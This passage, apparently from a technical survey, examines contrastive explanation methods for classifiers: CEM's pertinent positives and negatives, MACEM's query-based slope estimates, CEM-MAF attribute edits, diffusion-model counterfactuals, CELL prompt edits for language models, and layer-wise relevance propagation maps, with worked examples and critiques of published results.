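Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, drop the addition-only rule. They define a pertinent negative as the smallest change, measured by the sum of absolute values, that moves the input into another chosen class. A pertinent negative is then a counterfactual, so existing counterfactual software can compute it. For A against B, this definition gives the same answer as CEM, pixel 3 at 0.25, because changing that pixel closes the gap four times as fast as changing pixel 2.

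The two definitions give different results when we ask why the class is A rather than C. No addition can give C the highest score, so there is no pertinent negative in CEM's sense. With pixel 4 fully on, C reaches 4 and A is still at 5. Pixel 3 would have to reach 0.5 to bring A down to 4, but that would raise B to 5. A counterfactual does exist, because turning pixel 4 fully on and dimming pixel 2 to half makes A and C tie at 4, with B at 3.5.

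This counterfactual usefully shows that A scores higher than C partly because pixel 4 is off and partly because pixel 2 is on. Calling it a pertinent negative hides the role of pixel 2, the same confusion as with the late payments in the loan example. It seems better to use "pertinent negative" only for additions and call other changes counterfactuals.

Alibi makes it fairly easy to compare CEM with counterfactual explanations. In Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cfproto*, the library's counterfactual explainer has the same κ, β, γ and c settings as its CEM explainer, with the same defaults. If the counterfactual only adds features, the distinction between the two makes no practical difference for that input.

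### From adversarial attack to explanation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. CEM searches for pertinent negatives with a modified version of the elastic-net attack, a method for producing such inputs. Pin-Yu Chen worked on both methods. In one demonstration, the elastic-net attack altered a photograph of an ostrich so that a network labelled it "safe", "shoe shop" or "vacuum", although a person could see no difference.

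The attack uses the same hinge loss, elastic net and solver as CEM. It also runs nine searches of 1,000 steps, though c starts at 0.001 and β is usually 0.001. The attacker normally chooses the wrong class in advance, whereas CEM accepts any other class. The attack has no autoencoder term and may brighten or darken any pixel, as long as the values stay between 0 and 1.

CEM can only add features to the input, while an adversarial attacker can also remove them. An attacker who accepts any wrong class can make every change that CEM can, so the smallest pertinent negative is never smaller than the smallest such attack. It may be larger, or may not exist. But a pertinent negative can be interpreted in a way that an attack can't, because it consists entirely of features that were missing from the input.

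However, the rule doesn't ensure that the addition is recognisable. If adding faint specks to a black background changes the class with the lowest loss, CEM will return the specks. The explanation would be true of the classifier, since the specks do have to stay absent, but a reader would learn little about digits from it. Only the autoencoder term directly discourages such results, and it is off by default in Alibi. The problem gets worse with large colour images.

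### Finding a pertinent positive

For a pertinent positive, δ is the part of the input that the search keeps, and the classifier receives δ alone. Dhurandhar and colleagues minimise

c · f(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²

with

f(δ) = max{highest score of any other class − score of t, −κ}

The hinge term is now reversed, so it favors values of δ for which class t scores higher than every other class. With a base value of 0, each entry of δ lies between 0 and the feature's original value. The solver and the search over c are unchanged.

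For the four-pixel input, only pixels 1 and 2 contain anything to keep. At κ = 0, the method keeps neither, because a blank input gives all three classes a logit of 0. This tie minimizes the hinge term, and keeping no pixels minimizes the penalty on what is kept.

At κ = 0.5, A's logit must exceed every other logit by at least 0.5. Pixel 1 can't create this lead because it raises A and B equally. Pixel 2 gives A a lead over B equal to the pixel's brightness, so the pertinent positive is pixel 2 at 0.5, with logits of 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C. With β = 0.1, the search stays at 0 when c = 0.1, stops at 0.45 when c = 1, and reaches the required 0.5 when c = 10.

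Pixel 1 contributes three of A's five points on the original input, and an attribution by weights ranks it first. CEM leaves it out because it does not help separate A from B. This omission seems right for explaining the choice of A, but it will mislead a reader who assumes the pertinent positive lists everything that supports A.

The autoencoder has learned to reconstruct whole digits, but the search for pertinent positives uses it to score parts of digits. Dhurandhar and colleagues found that adding the autoencoder produced pertinent positives that contained all the pixels found without it, plus others. The results were easier to recognise as digits, but they were no longer the smallest parts that would keep the predicted class.

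Measurements raise another difficulty, because a smaller value is not really part of a larger one. Seldon's *Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) applied to Iris dataset* explains why a flower was classified as versicolor, one of three iris species, from its petal and sepal measurements. The pertinent negative moved the flower's measurements in among those of the virginica flowers, and the pertinent positive moved them away. One can read the pertinent positive as a clearer example of versicolor, but hardly as a set of features that the original flower contains.

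### Pertinent positives for simple models

Artelt and Hammer object that CEM offers no theoretical guarantees and that its results can depend heavily on how the terms in the function it minimizes are weighted. For simpler classifiers, they require the class to stay the same instead of including this as one of the terms, which removes the weight c and the search for its value.

The search for a pertinent positive has two phases. The first minimises the sum of the absolute values of the remaining features while keeping the class the same. This switches many features off, but also shrinks the others towards 0. The second phase keeps the switched-off features off and moves the others as close to their original values as possible without changing the class. If A must lead by 0.5 in the four-pixel case, the first phase sets pixel 2 to 0.5 and the second restores it to 1, which gives a more natural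 explanation because pixel 2 is fully on rather than half on.

The second phase does not help when the all-zero input already belongs to the right class, because there is nothing left to restore. Artelt and Hammer suggest giving only the pertinent negative in that case, or forcing some features to keep their original values.

For a linear classifier, both phases are linear programs, so standard software can either find the smallest possible sum or prove that no solution exists. The same holds for some classifiers that label an input by its nearest stored example. For classifiers with curved, quadratic boundaries, the problem is generally harder, and Artelt and Hammer use an approximate solver.

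They also list uniqueness among the possible guarantees, but a linear program can have several equally good solutions. In the counterfactual for C, dimming pixel 1 to half achieves the same minimum total change as dimming pixel 2, so the choice of pixel is not unique.

An even simpler method works for a linear classifier with two classes if every feature must either keep its full value or be switched off. It multiplies each value by its weight in favour of the predicted class, sorts the products, and keeps features from the largest product down until the classifier predicts that class. In tests with logistic regression, a linear classifier, the two-phase method kept as few features as this exact method on all four data sets.

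It kept only one feature in each dataset: one of 4 for irises, 9 for house prices, 13 for wines and 30 for breast tumours. The second phase reduced the average distance to the original values from 0.62 to 0.01 for irises and from 0.61 to almost 0 for wines, but made no difference for tumours. Artelt and Hammer rescaled the data so that 0 was the average value of each feature, and they left out every record in the class that the classifier assigns to an all-average record. House prices and tumours have only two classes, so the test covered only one class in each.

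They wanted the pertinent positive and the pertinent negative to have few features in common, because repeating features tells the user less. They describe the overlap in their results as relatively small, but their figures for logistic regression suggest it was complete, since the two explanations shared one feature on average and the pertinent positive contained only one. The quadratic classifier shows the same pattern. For example, the pertinent positive for tumours kept 12.6 features on average, and the pertinent negative changed all of them.

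This is unsurprising for a linear model, because the feature with the most influence on the class is often the one that adds the smallest penalty, whether the method keeps it or changes it. The two halves of the explanation then mean that one measurement is high enough for this class and would have to be different for another.

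## Searching in colour images and other high-dimensional inputs

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, because every pixel has a red, green and blue value. CEM can search an input of this size, since its objective works for any number of features. But the search needs a very large number of queries if the user can only query the classifier, and the addition it finds may be specks scattered across the image. Even an addition that forms a coherent region can be hard to interpret, because making a pixel redder or brighter does not obviously add anything to a picture.

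### Estimating slopes from queries

CEM's solver uses the slope of its objective function with respect to each feature. A bank that rents a credit model over the internet can't calculate these slopes, because it receives only the class probabilities. MACEM, the version of CEM for tabular data, estimates them by moving the input a small distance μ in each of q random directions and measuring how much the output changes.

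For a function F of d features, the standard estimate is

(d / q) × Σⱼ [(F(x + μuⱼ) − F(x)) / μ] × uⱼ

Each uⱼ is a random vector of length 1. The bracket is the slope of F along uⱼ, and multiplying it by uⱼ distributes that slope among the features. The factor d is needed because a random vector points only partly towards any one feature.

In the 2019 paper, Dhurandhar and colleagues print this formula with a second division by μ in front of the sum. This looks like a slip, since the formula as printed would make every slope 100 times too steep when μ is 0.01.

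The four-pixel classifier shows how averaging over more directions improves the estimate. A's lead over B is x₂ − 4x₃, so the true slopes are 0, 1, −4 and 0. Along the direction (½, ½, ½, ½), the lead falls by 1.5 per unit, which gives an estimate of 4 × (−1.5) × ½ = −3 for every pixel, wrong for all four. Averaging in the direction (½, −½, ½, −½) gives −4, 1, −4 and 1, which is right only for pixels 2 and 3. Adding the directions (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½) brings the average to exactly 0, 1, −4 and 0. The result is exact because the four directions are at right angles to each other. Random directions rarely are, so the error usually shrinks more slowly.

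The expected squared error has an upper bound that grows with (q + d)/q. MACEM's experiments used 50 directions per step:

| Input | Features | (q + d)/q with q = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan application (German Credit data) | 20 | 1.4 |
| Molecule (smell data) | 4,869 | 98 |
| 224 × 224 colour image | 150,528 | about 3,000 |

The bound leaves out a constant, so its growth matters more than the exact figures. For a linear function, the squared error is (d − 1)/q times the squared length of the true gradient. For the colour image, the typical error is about 55 times as long as the gradient, so a single estimate is almost entirely noise. Keeping the factor at 1.4 would take about 376,000 directions per step, which is more computation than raising each of the 150,528 values in turn.

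The bound also assumes that F is smooth, but MACEM's tests used only decision trees and random forests, which are collections of trees. A tree's output is constant between sudden jumps, so if μ is too small, moving the input usually leaves the output unchanged and the estimated slope is zero.

Categorical features cause the same difficulty, because MACEM rounds to the nearest category before each query and a small change usually rounds back to the original category. The 2019 paper describes a smoother alternative that gives each category a probability, samples categories accordingly and averages the classifier's outputs. This takes many queries per evaluation, and Dhurandhar and colleagues used rounding in their tests.

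Those tests covered five data sets with 6 to 4,869 features. With 50 directions and 100 steps, one search takes about 5,100 queries. Every pertinent negative that MACEM returned changed the class, but this is true by design. The opinions of two experts, who each judged 50 explanations of a decision tree without knowing which method had produced them, are more informative. The finance expert thought that 39 of MACEM's pertinent negatives would change the class, and the neuroscientist found 40 reasonable.

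The comparison method was LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's answers on altered copies of the input. LIME does not produce pertinent negatives, so Dhurandhar and colleagues built stand-ins by resetting the features that favoured the class to their base values. The experts accepted only 15 and 18 of these, but the stand-ins remove features instead of adding them, so the gap is weak evidence about LIME.

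### Additions that nobody would recognise

A search can still produce specks when it uses exact slopes. Suppose each value in the colour photograph has a slope of only 0.01 on the gap between two logits, and brightening half of the values favours the rival class. Raising that half by one brightness level out of 255 closes the gap by about 3 points, and nobody would see the difference. The penalty on absolute changes discourages such faint, widespread changes by concentrating the change in a few influential pixels, but the resulting specks are no easier to interpret. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* that a search for an explanation can collapse into an adversarial attack in this way.

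Small greyscale images can have this problem too. Luss, Chen and colleagues ran CEM on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pictures of clothes and shoes, in *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (2019, revised 2021). CEM usually changed a few pixels and left an image that looked much the same to a person. It changed one sneaker's classification to "sandal" for no visible reason, and it found no pertinent negative for one pair of trousers. Digits are easier because they have a more regular structure.

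CEM addresses this with the autoencoder term. An autoencoder trained on digits mostly learns to represent strokes, so it can reproduce a stroke that turns a 3 into a 5, which adds little to the penalty, but it loses a stray speck, which raises the penalty.

This depends on having enough similar images, which the brain-scan experiments lacked. Varied photographs are also difficult because an autoencoder may produce blurry reconstructions of all of them. If its reconstruction of a 224 × 224 colour photograph is off by 0.05 at every value, the squared error is 376 before the search changes anything. The search can then lower the penalty by smoothing away real detail, a change unrelated to the class.

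Even an accurate autoencoder would still evaluate only the changed image as a whole. Luss and colleagues note that the image can look realistic even when the added part means nothing to a person who sees it on its own.

### Adding attributes instead of brightness

Luss and colleagues propose CEM-MAF, which avoids both the specks and the problem of dark objects on pale backgrounds. MAF stands for "monotonic attribute functions". An attribute function measures how strongly an image shows something a person can name, such as heavy makeup or a fringe. In CEM-MAF, adding to an image means raising one or more of these measurements without lowering any of the others.

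The search varies a latent code, a short list of numbers that a generator network turns into a realistic image, instead of changing pixels directly. It therefore only tries images that the generator can make. For faces, the generator was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network misclassifies as real. For lesions and clothing, it was a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder whose codes can also produce new images.

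Let x be the original image, zₓ its code, G(z) the image made from a new code z, and gᵢ the attribute functions. The search minimises

γ · Σᵢ max{gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(G(z)), 0} + β · Σᵢ |gᵢ(G(z))| − c · min{highest score of any other class − score of t, κ} + η · ‖x − G(z)‖₂² + ν · ‖zₓ − z‖₂²

Some symbols have different meanings here than in CEM. The γ term penalises any attribute that drops below its original value, whereas in CEM γ weighted the autoencoder's error. The β term is meant to keep the number of added attributes small. The c term is CEM's hinge, which rewards a lead for another class until the lead reaches κ. The η term keeps the new image's pixels close to the original's, and the ν term keeps the two images' codes close.

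The method therefore penalises removing attributes but does not forbid it. In one example, the explanation for changing the classifier's prediction from woman to man included removing the woman's fringe. Luss and colleagues attribute this to using a penalty instead of a strict limit.

The reported settings suggest a more specific reason. The β term, as printed, counts all the attributes of the new image, including those the original already had. For faces, γ and β were both 100. If the fringe score falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the γ term rises by 50 and the β term falls by 50, so the attribute terms together don't penalise removing the fringe. β was only 1 for lesions and 0.01 for clothing, so there the penalty for removing attributes stays nearly intact. Someone using CEM-MAF should keep γ well above β, or penalise only increases in attribute scores.

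CEM's shrinkage step can't handle the β term, because that term applies to measurements of a generated image and not to the values that the search changes, so Luss and colleagues used ordinary gradient steps. They adjusted c much as CEM does, but started at 1 and halved it after each success. The program considers only images that the classifier assigns to another class with a score at least as high as the original class's initial score. It returns the one whose code is closest to the original's. Because of the score requirement, the change can be larger than needed to change the predicted class.

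Finding a pertinent positive doesn't require a generator. A segmentation program divides the colour image into about 200 patches, called superpixels, and the method searches for a small set of patches from which the classifier still gives the original class. The method assigns each patch a weight between 0 and 1, and penalises the total weight and any attribute that hiding patches seems to add. It then restores the patches one at a time, in order of weight, until the classifier gives the original class.

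### Results on faces, lesions and clothing

Luss and colleagues explained the decisions of a face classifier with eight classes, one for each combination of young or old, male or female, and smiling or not. They chose eleven attributes, including high cheekbones, heavy makeup and several hair colours. They left out smiling because it would not be useful to explain that a face would be classified as smiling if it smiled. In one pertinent negative, higher cheekbones changed the classification from young, male and not smiling to young, male and smiling.

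The skin lesion images had no attribute labels, so Luss and colleagues trained a type of VAE that encourages each number in the code to control a separate property. They picked ten of its 32 numbers, which corresponded to size, roundness, darkness and how well defined the border was. The classifier labelled one lesion a melanoma, a skin cancer, because it was not rounder. It would have labelled a rounder version a nevus, an ordinary mole. This fits what doctors know about melanomas, which tend to be asymmetrical.

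The lesion results also show how loose the idea of addition has become, since an explanation can add either darkness or lightness, or make a lesion either rounder or more oval. With learned features, the user decides which direction counts as "more", so keeping a pertinent negative distinct from an ordinary counterfactual takes some care.

For clothing, the four chosen features were sleeve length, shoe mass, heel length and waist size. CEM-MAF turned the trousers on which CEM had failed into a coat by adding sleeves and filling in the fabric between the legs. It turned the sneaker into an ankle boot by adding a heel and more fabric, which is much easier to understand than the sandal that CEM returned.

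Luss and colleagues compared the pertinent positives with LIME and with Grad-CAM, which uses gradients inside the network to make a heat map of important regions. The table shows the average number of pieces each method kept, and how often the classifier predicted the same class from those pieces alone. The pieces are patches for lesions and faces, and single pixels for clothes and shoes.

| Images | CEM-MAF | LIME | Grad-CAM |
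|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 25.8 (100%) | 79.3 (98.9%) | 174 (97.4%) |
| Faces | 11.1 (100%) | 66.0 (56.8%) | 32.0 (32.6%) |
| Clothes | 52.1 (100%) | 236 (95.1%) | 330 (58.0%) |
| Shoes | 38.9 (100%) | 240 (100%) | 210 (78.8%) |

CEM-MAF's 100% is expected because it keeps restoring pieces until the class is right, so the small number of pieces is the more informative result. Another test restored the pieces in order of importance and measured whether the classifier's confidence rose each time, with −1 as a perfect score. CEM-MAF did better than LIME on faces (−0.57 against −0.41) but worse on shoes (−0.41 against −0.58).

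Luss and colleagues also suggest using very small pertinent positives to find classifiers that base decisions on too little relevant information. In the 2020 version of the paper, they report that the pertinent positives for nevus lesions contained a single patch, which they attribute to a heavy bias towards that class in the data. The blank-image test described earlier would help show whether the classifier labels almost any nearly empty image a nevus.

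### The limits of a chosen vocabulary

CEM-MAF's main limitation is that its explanations can include only the attributes on its list. In the image of the man who starts to smile, his mouth visibly widens, but the explanation includes only his cheekbones because the list has no entry for the mouth. Similarly, if a lesion classifier relied on a ruler at the edge of the photograph, an explanation based on a list of sizes, shapes and shades could not include the ruler.

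The attribute functions can also be wrong. For faces, each one was a small network trained on 10,000 images. In the 2020 version, their accuracy on 1,000 test images ranged from 63.7% for an oval face to 93.5% for grey hair, with brown hair at 76.3% and high cheekbones at 84.5%. According to one explanation, the classifier labels a woman as young because her face is not oval. The oval-face network was wrong on more than a third of the test images, so it is hard to know whether her face became more oval in the new image. Luss and colleagues leave robustness to such errors for future work.

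The generator also limits the search, because it can't produce a feature it never learned. Luss and colleagues argue in the 2020 version that a good model of images similar to the input should be enough, so the generator doesn't need to model all possible images. This seems reasonable, but they did not test it.

### What 200 people thought of the explanations

Luss and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations. They recruited 200 people with jobs in information technology through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person completed 24 trials, with faces drawn from a set of 76. In each trial, participants saw the classifier's answer with one explanation and rated how useful the explanation was. They then saw a second explanation from another method and rated how much it added.

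In the first survey, 100 people compared CEM-MAF, LIME and Grad-CAM. They found CEM-MAF slightly more useful, both alone and as a second explanation. Its advantage over Grad-CAM is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0018 and 0.0006). The other 100 people rated the two halves of CEM-MAF separately. The pertinent negative accounted for most of the advantage, and the pertinent positive did about as well as Grad-CAM.

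It is not clear that people preferred the pertinent negatives because they were contrastive. A pertinent negative came with words, such as "high cheekbones", while the other methods showed highlighted patches that people had to interpret. LIME was also limited to the same number of patches as the pertinent positive, which is fewer than it would normally show. A fairer test would put all the explanations into words.

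The study measured how useful people found the explanations, not whether they understood the classifier better. Luss and colleagues considered asking people to predict the classifier's answers, but thought this would favour methods that show more of the image. The participants were also unrepresentative, with 157 men and 40 women among those who gave their sex.

### Counterfactual images from diffusion models

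More recent work mostly uses diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. To make a counterfactual, a program adds some noise to the original photograph and then removes it, while gradients from the classifier steer the result towards another class. The classifier learned from clean images, so it may give poor guidance on noisy ones. Early methods such as DiME solved this by fully cleaning the image at every step, which is slow.

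*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by keeping the noise at one level. The program mixes 60% of the input with 40% noise, and a network trained on such mixtures predicts a clean image in a single pass. The program then uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the noisy version, predicts a new clean image, and repeats this up to 15 times. Masks confine the changes to the regions that matter most to the classifier. The search stops once the target class reaches a probability of 85%, which for two classes is equivalent to a κ of about 1.7 in logits.

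On 256 × 256 photographs of faces, FiRe changed the classifier's answer about smiling in 99.9% of cases, against 99.4% for *MaskDiME* (2026), the strongest recent method in the comparison, and 97.0% for DiME. FiRe's images were also more realistic by a standard measure that compares their statistics with those of real photographs. A perfect match scores 0, and FiRe scored 1.98, MaskDiME 2.51 and DiME 18.10.

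FiRe's edits also changed an average of 1.22 attributes other than smiling, compared with 2.63 for DiME. Without early stopping, FiRe's average rose to 1.42. With only 20% noise, it rose to 3.16, and the method succeeded 87.3% of the time.

FiRe took 6.4 minutes to generate 1,000 counterfactuals for smaller, 128 × 128 faces, about a third of the time MaskDiME needed. But FiRe needs a new generator for each data set, and training one took between 8.5 and 20.4 hours on four graphics processors, while MaskDiME needs no training of its own.

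These methods can delete or replace anything, so their images are counterfactuals and not pertinent negatives. In Zeng and colleagues' medical test, a classifier had learned to detect pacemakers in chest X-rays, and FiRe changed its decision in every case by removing the pacemaker. Finding pertinent negatives with such a method would require an extra rule against removal, perhaps with attribute functions like those in CEM-MAF.

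### Realistic images can still mislead

A generator learns which features usually go together, which can hide what the classifier does. Oueslati and colleagues built a diffusion model that lets the user switch named concepts on and off. Switching on "smiling" changed the classifier's answer in 97.9% of cases. Trying to add beards to women, a combination that is rare in the training photographs, changed it in only 1.3%. A competing method that follows the classifier more closely succeeded in 74.8%, although the beards looked pasted on.

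Oueslati and colleagues present the low figure as a strength because their model follows the patterns in the data. It may be one for an image editor, but it looks more like a weakness for explaining a classifier, where the goal is to find out how the classifier would respond to a beard, however rare. If the generator doesn't draw the missing feature, the search can't report it as a pertinent negative, and the user may wrongly conclude that the feature makes no difference.

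In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that the field puts too much weight on realism and small changes. A classifier can have accidental quirks even among realistic images, and a search for the smallest change tends to find them. They care more about whether an image correctly shows what the classifier uses than about how good it looks.

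Their own method first trains a smoother copy of the classifier and follows the copy's gradients, so the search gets past small irregularities in the original. It accepts an image only if the original classifier's prediction changes. After finding one counterfactual, it blocks that change and looks for a different one. For a photograph that the classifier labels "blond", one counterfactual might darken the hair and another might add a beard. CEM would benefit from repeating its search in this way, because it returns only one pertinent negative even when there are several.

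Real examples can also guide a search. Seldon's counterfactual explainer can pull the changed input towards a prototype, which is the average code of nearby training examples from another class. This makes scattered specks less likely, but it requires training data and an encoder that gives similar images similar codes.

*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* avoids a search by comparing a teapot directly with the most similar vase, but the resulting explanations are long. The typical explanation listed about 17 concepts even when the method used only those that made up the top quarter of the total relevance, and about 100 when it used those in the bottom quarter.

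### Edits to text

Language models pose a different problem because they produce sentences instead of choosing from a list of classes, and words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) replaces the numerical changes with edits to the prompt, and the change of class with a score that compares two responses. The user chooses the score, which might measure how strongly the new response contradicts the old one or how much less helpful it is.

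The method splits the prompt into pieces of one or more words, hides some of them, and uses a second language model to fill the gaps. It sends each edited prompt to the model under study and scores the response. It tries to push the score past a chosen threshold with as few edits as possible. In one example, the prompt was a question about right-wing conservatism, and the model replied that political trends are complex. When the question was only about conservatism, the model gave the opposite answer.

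The simpler version of the method tries editing each piece of the prompt in turn, keeps the best edit, and repeats with the remaining pieces. A prompt with 10 pieces needs up to 55 queries, and one with 100 pieces needs up to 5,050. The full version, CELL, works within a fixed number of queries. It starts from several edited prompts, tries variations of each, and gradually concentrates on the ones that score best.

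Luss and colleagues tested both versions on 500 prompts about moral questions. With prompts split into pairs of words, CELL found a contradictory response from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 71% of the prompts, and the simpler version for 59%. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 79% and 66%. The edits changed about a quarter of the words. Less helpful responses were easier to find, and CELL found one for 95% of the prompts on both models.

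They also tried asking a language model to rewrite the prompt so that the new response would contradict the original response. This worked for only 12% to 15% of prompts, compared with 75% to 85% for CELL. However, the rewriting model had only one attempt, while CELL could keep trying until it passed the required score.

Language models often give different responses to the same prompt. CELL's contradiction score compares the original response with itself and with the response to the edited prompt, but not with a second response to the original prompt. Some of the contradictions might therefore have appeared without any edit. A user can check this by running both prompts several times.

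CELL can delete words from a prompt, such as "right-wing", so its explanations are counterfactuals in the same sense as the diffusion images. A pertinent negative for text would allow only insertions. The base value would be easy to choose, since it is the absence of the word.

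## Computing a contrastive relevance map

CEM and the methods derived from it change the input and check how the classifier responds. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and its contrastive variant (CLRP) instead explain the decision on the unchanged input, using only one or two backward passes through the network and no search. Gu and colleagues needed about 0.18 seconds per LRP map for colour photographs on a graphics processor.

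### Dividing a logit among the pixels

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. In most image classifiers, a function called ReLU then replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. LRP works through the layers in reverse:

1. Run the classifier on the input and record every activation.
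2. Give the chosen class its own logit as relevance, and give every other class zero.
3. Divide each unit's relevance among its inputs, in proportion to what each input contributed to the unit's total.
4. Add up the shares that each lower unit receives, which gives that unit's relevance. Repeat from step 3 until the relevance reaches the pixels.

The basic rule for step 3 is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

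Here xᵢ is the activation of the lower unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between it and the higher unit j, and Rⱼ is the relevance of j. The shares of each unit's relevance add up to 1, so the total stays the same from layer to layer and the pixels' relevances add up to the logit. Bach and colleagues included this property, called conservation, in their definition of LRP.

Conservation alone does not make a map meaningful. In the four-pixel example, A has a logit of 5, which would be conserved by a map with 1.25 at every pixel or by one with all 5 points on pixel 1. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) use these two kinds of map to show that the explanation depends on the rule for dividing relevance.

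The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 10 from one input and −9 from another, its total is 1, and the rule assigns the inputs 10 times and −9 times the unit's relevance. The z⁺ rule avoids this by ignoring negative weights:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ⁺) × Rⱼ

Here w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so every share now lies between 0 and 1.

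However, the z⁺ rule hides evidence against the class. Suppose pixel 3 is slightly on, at 0.2, which lowers A's logit to 4.6. The basic rule gives the four pixels relevances of 3, 2, −0.4 and 0, while the z⁺ rule gives them 2.76, 1.84, 0 and 0. Both maps add up to 4.6, but the z⁺ map subtracts the 0.4 from pixels 1 and 2 and doesn't show that pixel 3 counts against A. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that using a map without negative values means assuming there is no contradictory evidence.

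Pixels need a different rule, because rescaling can make them negative. The zᵝ rule uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can have, l and h:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [(xᵢwᵢⱼ − lᵢwᵢⱼ⁺ − hᵢwᵢⱼ⁻) / Σₖ (xₖwₖⱼ − lₖwₖⱼ⁺ − hₖwₖⱼ⁻)] × Rⱼ

Here w⁻ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. In the numerator, a pixel with a positive weight contributes its distance above the lowest value times the weight. A pixel with a negative weight contributes its distance below the highest value times the weight's absolute value, so a dark pixel can receive relevance because it is dark.

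Montavon and colleagues derive both rules by comparing the input with a reference input at which the unit's total is zero. For the z⁺ rule, they reach the reference by dimming the inputs with positive weights. For the zᵝ rule, they also brighten the inputs with negative weights. In the four-pixel case, the zᵝ reference for class A has pixels 1 and 2 at about 0.29 and pixel 3 at about 0.71. Pixel 3 is mostly on in this reference and off in the input, so the zᵝ rule attributes part of A's logit to pixel 3 being off, much as integrated gradients did with the white baseline.

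### Why the maps hardly depend on the class

Gu and colleagues tested LRP on AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used the zᵝ rule for the first layer and the z⁺ rule for the layers above. For each photograph, they made one map for each of the three most probable classes and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the hundred most probable. For each network, the four maps were almost identical.

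They attribute the similarity between the maps for different classes to the record of which units were active. A unit that ReLU has set to zero contributed nothing, so it gets no relevance for any class. A max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest activation in each small region, sends relevance back only to the unit that produced it. These ReLU masks and pooling switches depend on the photograph and not on the class, so the same pixels receive relevance for every class.

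This explains why the maps cover the same pixels, but not why the values at those pixels are so similar, because two classes could use the same active units in very different proportions. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) reject Gu and colleagues' explanation and attribute the similarity to the z⁺ rule, which prevents any share from being negative.

Suppose, for example, that every layer has two units, and each unit passes 75% of its relevance to the unit directly below and 25% to the other one. One class starts with all its relevance on the left and another with all of it on the right. One layer down, the left unit has 75% of the relevance for the first class and 25% for the second. After two layers the figures are 62.5% and 37.5%, and after ten layers they are 50.05% and 49.95%. Each layer averages the relevance again, which halves the difference between the classes.

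Negative shares can prevent this. If each unit passes 150% of its relevance to the unit directly below and −50% to the other, the shares still add up to 100%, but the difference between the classes doubles at every layer. This doubling may also help explain why the basic rule produces noisy maps in deep networks.

Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. They also tested this by replacing the relevance at a late layer with random numbers and passing them back through the network. In a network with only six layers, the z⁺ rule turned two unrelated sets of random numbers into results with a median cosine similarity above 0.999999, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The basic rule uses the same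 masks and switches, but its results did not converge.

Shallow networks should suffer less, and an experiment by Montavon and colleagues is consistent with this. They trained a network with one hidden layer to detect a digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The zᵝ rule assigned most of the relevance to the target digit.

The shared map also looks much like the photograph, which convergence does not explain. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer an explanation for the z⁺ rule and several similar methods in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They proved that, in a network with one large hidden layer of random weights, rules that filter out negative terms approximately reproduce the input. A sharp outline of a zebra in the map is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything about zebras.

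### Mixing the rules

Using different rules in different layers can make LRP more sensitive to the class. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, studied a combination of rules that many researchers had already adopted. The fully connected layers near the output, where most of the separation between classes happens, use the basic rule or a slightly stabilised version of it, which keeps negative weights. The convolutional layers below use a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately and includes the z⁺ rule as a special case.

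Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside a box drawn around the object. They tested VGG16 on ImageNet and a shallower network on Pascal VOC, whose photographs often contain several kinds of object. The table gives the results for objects whose boxes covered at most a quarter of the picture. The mixture shown is the one with the best overall results. It counts positive contributions twice as heavily as negative ones and, at the pixel layer, spreads relevance evenly over each unit's inputs.

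| Rule | Pascal VOC | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 31% | 40% |
| Basic rule in every layer | 24% | 24% |
| z⁺ rule in every layer | 16% | 31% |
| Equal relevance at every pixel | 10% | 13% |

The z⁺ rule does worse than the basic rule on Pascal VOC but better on ImageNet. This would be expected, because the z⁺ rule highlights every object regardless of class, and the ImageNet test had only one labelled class per picture. The different depths of the two networks probably also matter, since the basic rule gets noisier with depth.

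The mixture's advantage is smaller for large objects. Over all ImageNet objects, the best mixture put 71% of the relevance inside the box, compared with 70% for the z⁺ rule and 69% for a mixture that used the z⁺ rule for the convolutional layers.

Sixt and colleagues also tested mixtures and concluded that they do not solve the underlying problem. In VGG16, the fully connected layers could make whole regions of the map stronger or weaker, but the convolutional layers still determined the detail within each region. In ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the mixture did not prevent convergence across the whole image.

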